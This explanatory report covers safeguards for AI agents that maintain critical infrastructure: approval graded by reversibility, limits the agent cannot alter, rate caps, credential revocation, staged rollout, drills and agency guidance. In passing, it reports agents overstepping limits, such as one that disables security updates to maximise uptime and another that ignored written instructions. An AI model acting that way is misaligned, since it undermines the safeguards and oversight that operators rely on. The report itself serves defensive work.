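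Saul (2026), who manages Amazon's incident response team for cloud customers, recommends working out before an incident what staff can isolate without stopping production, and what the operator would lose by doing nothing. *AI-IRS*, a framework from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), adds that operators should prepare for partial shutdowns because staff who can't tell how far an AI failure has spread may turn off far more than they need to.

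This kind of planning is weakest when several things fail together. Ten possible losses make 45 pairs, which is too many to rehearse. The operator can start with pairs that depend on the same power supply, login system or supplier, because those are the most likely to fail together.

An agent that stops working is easier to plan for than one that keeps working and does harm. Planning for the second case requires limits on what the agent may do.

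### Authority graded by reversibility

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a year and 2% are wrong. Automated checks catch 80% of those 40 errors, leaving 8. If 5% of actions are irreversible and errors are spread evenly across all actions, an average of 0.4 errors a year will be both uncaught and irreversible, or one every two and a half years.

The operator could require an engineer's approval for the 100 irreversible actions, about two a week. At 20 minutes each, this would take 33 hours a year, compared with 667 hours for approving all 2,000 actions. If the engineer catches 80% of the errors that the checks missed, one will get through every 12.5 years on average.

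In the earlier model, a reviewer who catches 80% of the bad proposals also objects to about 12% of the sound ones, or 12 a year.

Approval is also worth less if the same evidence misleads both the checks and the engineer.

| Remaining errors that also mislead the engineer | Irreversible errors that get through each year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| 25% | 0.16 | 6 years |
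| 50% | 0.24 | 4 years |
| All | 0.40 | 2.5 years, the same as without approval |

The timing of the checks matters too. Testing the service after a repair can catch a bad restart in time to undo it, but it can't bring back deleted records. Two of the 100 irreversible actions each year are wrong. If only half of the errors the checks catch are caught before the agent acts, then without approval 1.2 errors a year do permanent harm, three times the original figure. Errors may also be more common in irreversible actions, since agents and their developers have less practice with them.

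Approval does nothing about the other 7.6 uncaught errors. The operator is relying on someone to notice them and reverse them in time.

Whether an action is reversible can depend on the circumstances. An operator can recover from deleting a database only while a good backup exists. Reopening a valve won't undo the damage if the pressure surge from closing it has already burst a main. Two steps that are harmless on their own can also cause permanent loss together, as when an agent clears out old backups one day and deletes the database the next. Software separate from the agent should therefore check conditions at the moment of action and block a deletion unless there is a recent backup that staff have successfully restored.

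Cybersecurity agencies in five countries use a broader test in their May 2026 guidance on agents. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they want human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as for system resets and deleting critical records. A reset is usually reversible, but it can cut off a hospital while the system restarts.

### Limits the agent cannot alter

A limit works only if the agent cannot change it. Written instructions alone did not stop the PocketOS agent. An agent can also undermine a safeguard while pursuing its assigned goal. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* repeats the May guidance's example of an agent that is told to maximise uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts.

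The strongest limits are physical, such as a relief valve that opens at a set pressure. Other limits include restricted credentials and a small program that checks each command before passing it on. All of these limits take engineering time, and they will sometimes block a repair that would have worked. They also protect only the quantities that someone chose to limit.

A cap on how quickly an agent can make changes requires the least foresight. If an agent can reconfigure a pump every 10 seconds, it could spread a bad setting to 360 pumps in an hour. With a cap of five pumps an hour, and staff who notice trouble within two hours, the same mistake would reach at most ten pumps. The cap works equally well whether the cause is a bad model update, a corrupted file or an attacker. It would also slow legitimate emergency changes, so engineers need a way to lift it that the agent can't use.

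Disconnecting the machine an agent runs on may not be enough to stop it. Participants in a workshop run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out that agents have access to many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The operator has to be able to cancel the agent's credentials everywhere at once, which is much easier if the agent doesn't share them with staff or other programs.

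### Stopping repeated repairs

Each failed repair suggests that the agent has misunderstood the problem, so its next attempt is less likely to work. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 incidents. Its first attempt resolves 60%, its second resolves 30% of those left, and its third resolves 10% of the rest. Each failed attempt has a 5% chance of making the outage much worse.

| Attempt | Incidents resolved | Outages made much worse |
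|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 20 |
| Second | 120 | 14 |
| Third | 28 | 13 |

The second attempt resolves about nine incidents for every outage it worsens, while the third resolves only about two, so this operator might reasonably stop the agent after two attempts.

Separate software should keep the count by equipment, not by diagnosis. Otherwise an agent that changes its diagnosis starts again from zero, and two agents could take turns on the same server. The rule means waiting for an engineer, so the operator still needs a safe holding action until one arrives.

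### Staged rollout on varied hardware and load

Releasing an update to a few sites first limits the harm from faults that appear quickly. The choice of sites affects which faults appear. Suppose an operator has 30 sites, of which 20 use one type of controller, eight use another and two use a third. If it picks three sites at random, it has an 81% chance of missing the rarest type. Picking one site of each type still takes only three sites and includes every type.

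Load is harder to vary because operators don't control when peaks occur. Engineers can create a peak by sending extra traffic to the updated machines while the old version handles the rest. In the simplified version of the Microsoft outage, servers normally ran at 0.60 units and stalled above 0.75. Running a few updated servers at 0.80 would have exposed the fault months earlier, though it would have risked a small outage that engineers were ready for.

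If a staged rollout has four stages of a week each, an operator with monthly updates will almost always be running two versions, and staff have to know which one they are working with. Data files, prompts and settings need the same stages as software, since Cloudflare's bad file reached every machine even though the change that caused it was being rolled out gradually.

### Rollback, and recovery without it

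Engineers have to save a model together with its prompts, notes, thresholds and data files, because nobody has tested an old model with new prompts. They should also practise rolling back on one site to check that the saved version loads.

Rolling back an update becomes less reliable over time, because other programs change and the old version may be unable to read records that the new one has written. For each update, an operator can set a date after which it no longer relies on rollback. After that date, it needs a way to rebuild the system from stored copies.

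Rebuilding takes longer than most people expect. If 100 servers each need half an hour of an engineer's time, four engineers will take 12.5 hours. An operator that can tolerate only four hours of downtime needs 13 engineers or a tested program to do the work. The operator also needs backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, a way to log in when the network is down, and a way to limit demand while the first machines restart.

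### Separate zones and spare capacity

A failure zone is a group of equipment that can fail without taking other groups down. Zones help only if those still working after a failure can carry the full load. If an operator has *z* equal zones and wants to survive losing *k* of them, it can use at most (*z* − *k*)/*z* of its total capacity.

| Zones | Usable capacity, surviving one loss | Usable capacity, surviving two losses |
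|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | None |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

The last column matters because maintenance often takes one zone out of service before another fails. Using more zones reduces the spare equipment needed, but each added zone brings more software, staff training and connections that can go wrong.

The separation between zones is also easy to lose by accident. One agent with access to every zone can damage all of them, and so can one update installed everywhere on the same night. Moving load between zones can spread an overload, as it did at Microsoft, so each zone has to reject any load beyond its capacity. Some customers will then lose service so that the rest can keep it.

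Using a completely different system as the backup gives the strongest separation. IBTimes UK's *From FAA Flight Halts to NSA Net* reports that when the classified internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) failed in November 2026, officials told CNN that other secure networks could still carry urgent intelligence to the president. Those networks didn't restore the agency's ordinary work, but they protected its most important function.

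### Manual operation and drills

Operators can switch to manual operation without diagnosing the software, which makes it a good defence against unknown faults. When Delta Air Lines had a problem with the automated calculation of aircraft weight and balance on 22 November 2026, it used "manual workarounds" to dispatch flights safely, though with delays (Phillips, 2026, *Bessent Downplays Bank Outage Fears*). Phillips doesn't link the failure to AI.

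People can usually keep only part of a service going, as at Delta. If a water company has 40 pumping stations and each crew can run five by hand, it needs eight crews to run them all. With three crews, it can run 15 stations, and it should choose those 15 before an emergency.

Drills show whether the plan works and keep skills from fading. In a useful drill, the operator turns the agent off without warning, halfway through a repair, and measures how long staff take to find out what it had changed. The first drills should happen at quiet times, since a drill could itself cause an outage. But these show little about how staff would cope during a storm, so the operator has to make later drills harder.

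A run of successful drills is weaker evidence than it looks. After 12 successful monthly drills, the operator can be 95% confident only that the chance of failing the next one is below 22%. Failed drills are usually more valuable, because they reveal something to fix.

### Contract terms on supplier updates

Many of these safeguards depend on the supplier. An operator can't stage an update it doesn't know about or return to a version the supplier has withdrawn. Besides advance notice and a fixed model version, the operator can ask for time to test the next version and continued access to the old one for a set period.

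*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, adds several terms. Suppliers should explain what AI their products contain and where the models run, and tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. Operators should be able to turn AI features off, and should ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to the supplier.

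A large utility can negotiate such terms more easily than a small one, which may have to accept a standard contract or buy a simpler product. Compensation doesn't restore the water supply after an outage. The right to turn a feature off is probably the most useful term, because it helps even when the supplier doesn't know what has gone wrong.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks of operators

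CISA published the guidance on 3 December 2025 with Australia's cyber agency and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. It covers machine learning, language models and AI agents in operational technology, meaning the hardware and software that control physical equipment. It is voluntary, and its four principles are to understand AI, consider whether to use it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

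As a first practical step, the agencies ask operators to check whether established technology would do the job. They note that AI usually makes the overall system more complex. They also conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

If an operator goes ahead, the agencies recommend an architecture that limits what the AI can reach. Plant systems should send data to the AI without giving it a permanent connection back in. This advice favours systems that recommend actions over systems that take them, because a failure predictor needs only the outgoing data, while an agent that carries out repairs also needs to send commands.

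Testing should begin on equipment built for the purpose, then move to realistic systems outside production, including real hardware, and only then to the live plant. After that, operators should:

- list every AI component and everything that depends on it
- log inputs and outputs, with the AI's actions under their own identity
- record a known good state and the limits of safe behaviour
- compare false alarms with how often real failures occur
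- set thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI systems

The agencies want a human in the loop when AI directly influences control, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice. They ask for failsafes that return each process to conventional automation or manual control. Safety and incident response plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Staff should keep their manual skills and learn to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

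Most of this fits the evidence on failures well, but the agencies leave operators to set the difficult numbers. Their fictional example is a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. It has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but requires only that false alarms be "rare". The only risk it lists is replacing equipment too early. A missed failure could be much worse, and a model could meet both targets while missing the rare failure that destroys the generator.

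The agencies also recommend continually refining models with new plant data, but do not discuss how repairs distort that data. An operator that followed this advice literally could train a model on its own false alarms.

### Later guidance on agents

The May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, makes over 100 recommendations in 30 pages, according to Mondaq's *Multi Agency Guidance On Securing Agentic AI Systems*. Its main advice is stricter than the December document's. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026), tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems.

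Taken strictly, that would rule out an agent that repairs a power or water control system. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* describes a more gradual approach from the same document, in which operators start with low-risk tasks and give an agent more autonomy as security controls mature. The agencies don't say how to measure maturity, so operators have to set their own measure, such as a number of independent actions without a serious error.

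In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks its operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told it to take. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, but can also apply to those that use them.

Two recommendations in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* would suit any operator. The first is to decide in advance when to shut an agent down, including when its monitors fail. The second is to confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work before restarting it.

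The definition leaves out many maintenance errors. An agent that misdiagnoses a pump and carries out a permitted but useless repair has broken no control, so most of the eight uncaught errors in the earlier example might not count. NIST may fill this gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency is considering adding a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions to its main incident guide.

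Sector regulators are also starting to act. In November 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, released a framework for banks' use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*. CISA and its partners noted in 2025 that international AI standards were still written mainly for office and data-centre systems rather than physical plant.

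### Patch quickly or test fully?

Staged rollout conflicts with security because each day of testing leaves a known vulnerability open. Two outages in November 2026 made this conflict a public issue. On 16 November, JPMorgan Chase had trouble processing transactions, and customers of several other large US banks reported disruptions. The NSA network failed the next day. Nothing in the reports suggests that an AI agent installed the updates, so these outages are evidence about updates but not about AI maintenance systems.

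The evidence linking an outage to a patch is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the outage followed an attempt to patch major flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Some systems then failed to restart, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued*. The NSA mentioned only scheduled maintenance, which is compatible with Clayton's account but doesn't suggest that the work was rushed. The newspaper also reports that AI tools helped researchers exploit the PHP flaws, which doesn't mean AI found them.

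The evidence linking botched patches to the bank outages is weaker. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, that botched patches were linked to both the NSA and bank outages. But according to IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, Warner himself called his assessment preliminary and named no affected systems.

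The *Washington Sun* reported that bank executives and the NSA, in private talks with Congress, had blamed outages on patches for AI-discovered flaws. The Insider's *Конгресс США уведомили, что массовые сбои компьютерных систем вызваны попытками устранить уязвимости* attributes that report to three sources familiar with the talks. IBTimes UK's *NSA's Classified Communications Network Goes Down* reports that JPMorgan blamed a software bug in its own hardware systems. A patch could have introduced that bug, but the bank's explanation doesn't establish whether one did.

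| Claim | Support | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A patch led to the NSA outage | Clayton, speaking publicly | Fairly strong |
| Patches led to the bank outages | Warner's spokesperson and anonymous sources | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| The November outages had a common cause | Clayton saw no sign of a link | Not established |

The headline of Tangermann (2026), *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, therefore overstates AI's role. The article describes people overloading systems with fixes for flaws that AI had revealed.

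Operators are under pressure to patch. Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to figures from the security company Qualys in *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (2026). If one patch in 1,000 caused an outage, an operator that installed 60 patches a month would have an outage about every 17 months. At 1,200 patches a month, it would have more than one outage a month.

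Some people in the industry blame the outages on poor implementation. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. On this view, better maps of how systems connect and faster testing would have prevented much of the disruption.

Others see the disruption as an unavoidable phase. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching to closing a cracked bridge, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. He expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent likened the disruption to the sore arm after a vaccine.

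The two readings are partly compatible. A single operator has little control over how many flaws researchers find, but it controls how carefully it installs each fix and how many systems a bad fix can reach. It is less clear whether the phase will end. AI may work through the old flaws, as Steinhauer hopes, but new code adds more, and stronger models may find flaws that today's models miss. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told the *Washington Sun* that he expects the race to continue as models improve.

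For any one patch, the operator can compare the risk of installing it untested with the risk of delaying it. Suppose an untested patch has a 2% chance of causing a $1 million outage, and a week of testing cuts that to 0.5%. Testing saves $15,000 on average. If a successful attack would cost $10 million, the delay is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack through the unpatched flaw is below about 0.02% a day.

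Few flaws reach that level for a typical operator. Of 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 1,363, or 1.4%, according to Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck. This supports patching those few immediately and properly testing the patches for the rest. But the count includes only known attacks, and attackers can start exploiting another flaw overnight. CISA warned on 30 November that AI attack tools let intruders work faster and hit more targets, although the tools exploit the same kinds of weakness (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

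An operator can often avoid both extremes. It can disconnect a vulnerable system from the internet while it tests the patch, if the service can run that way for a few days. It can also shorten the stages without skipping any. A patch that stops machines from restarting, as Clayton described at the NSA, should show up within minutes on the first few machines, so even a two-hour first stage would limit the damage. A fault like Microsoft's, which stayed hidden for over three months, would go undetected in either a two-hour stage or a two-week one. For that kind of fault, the operator has to rely on spare capacity and a practised way to recover.
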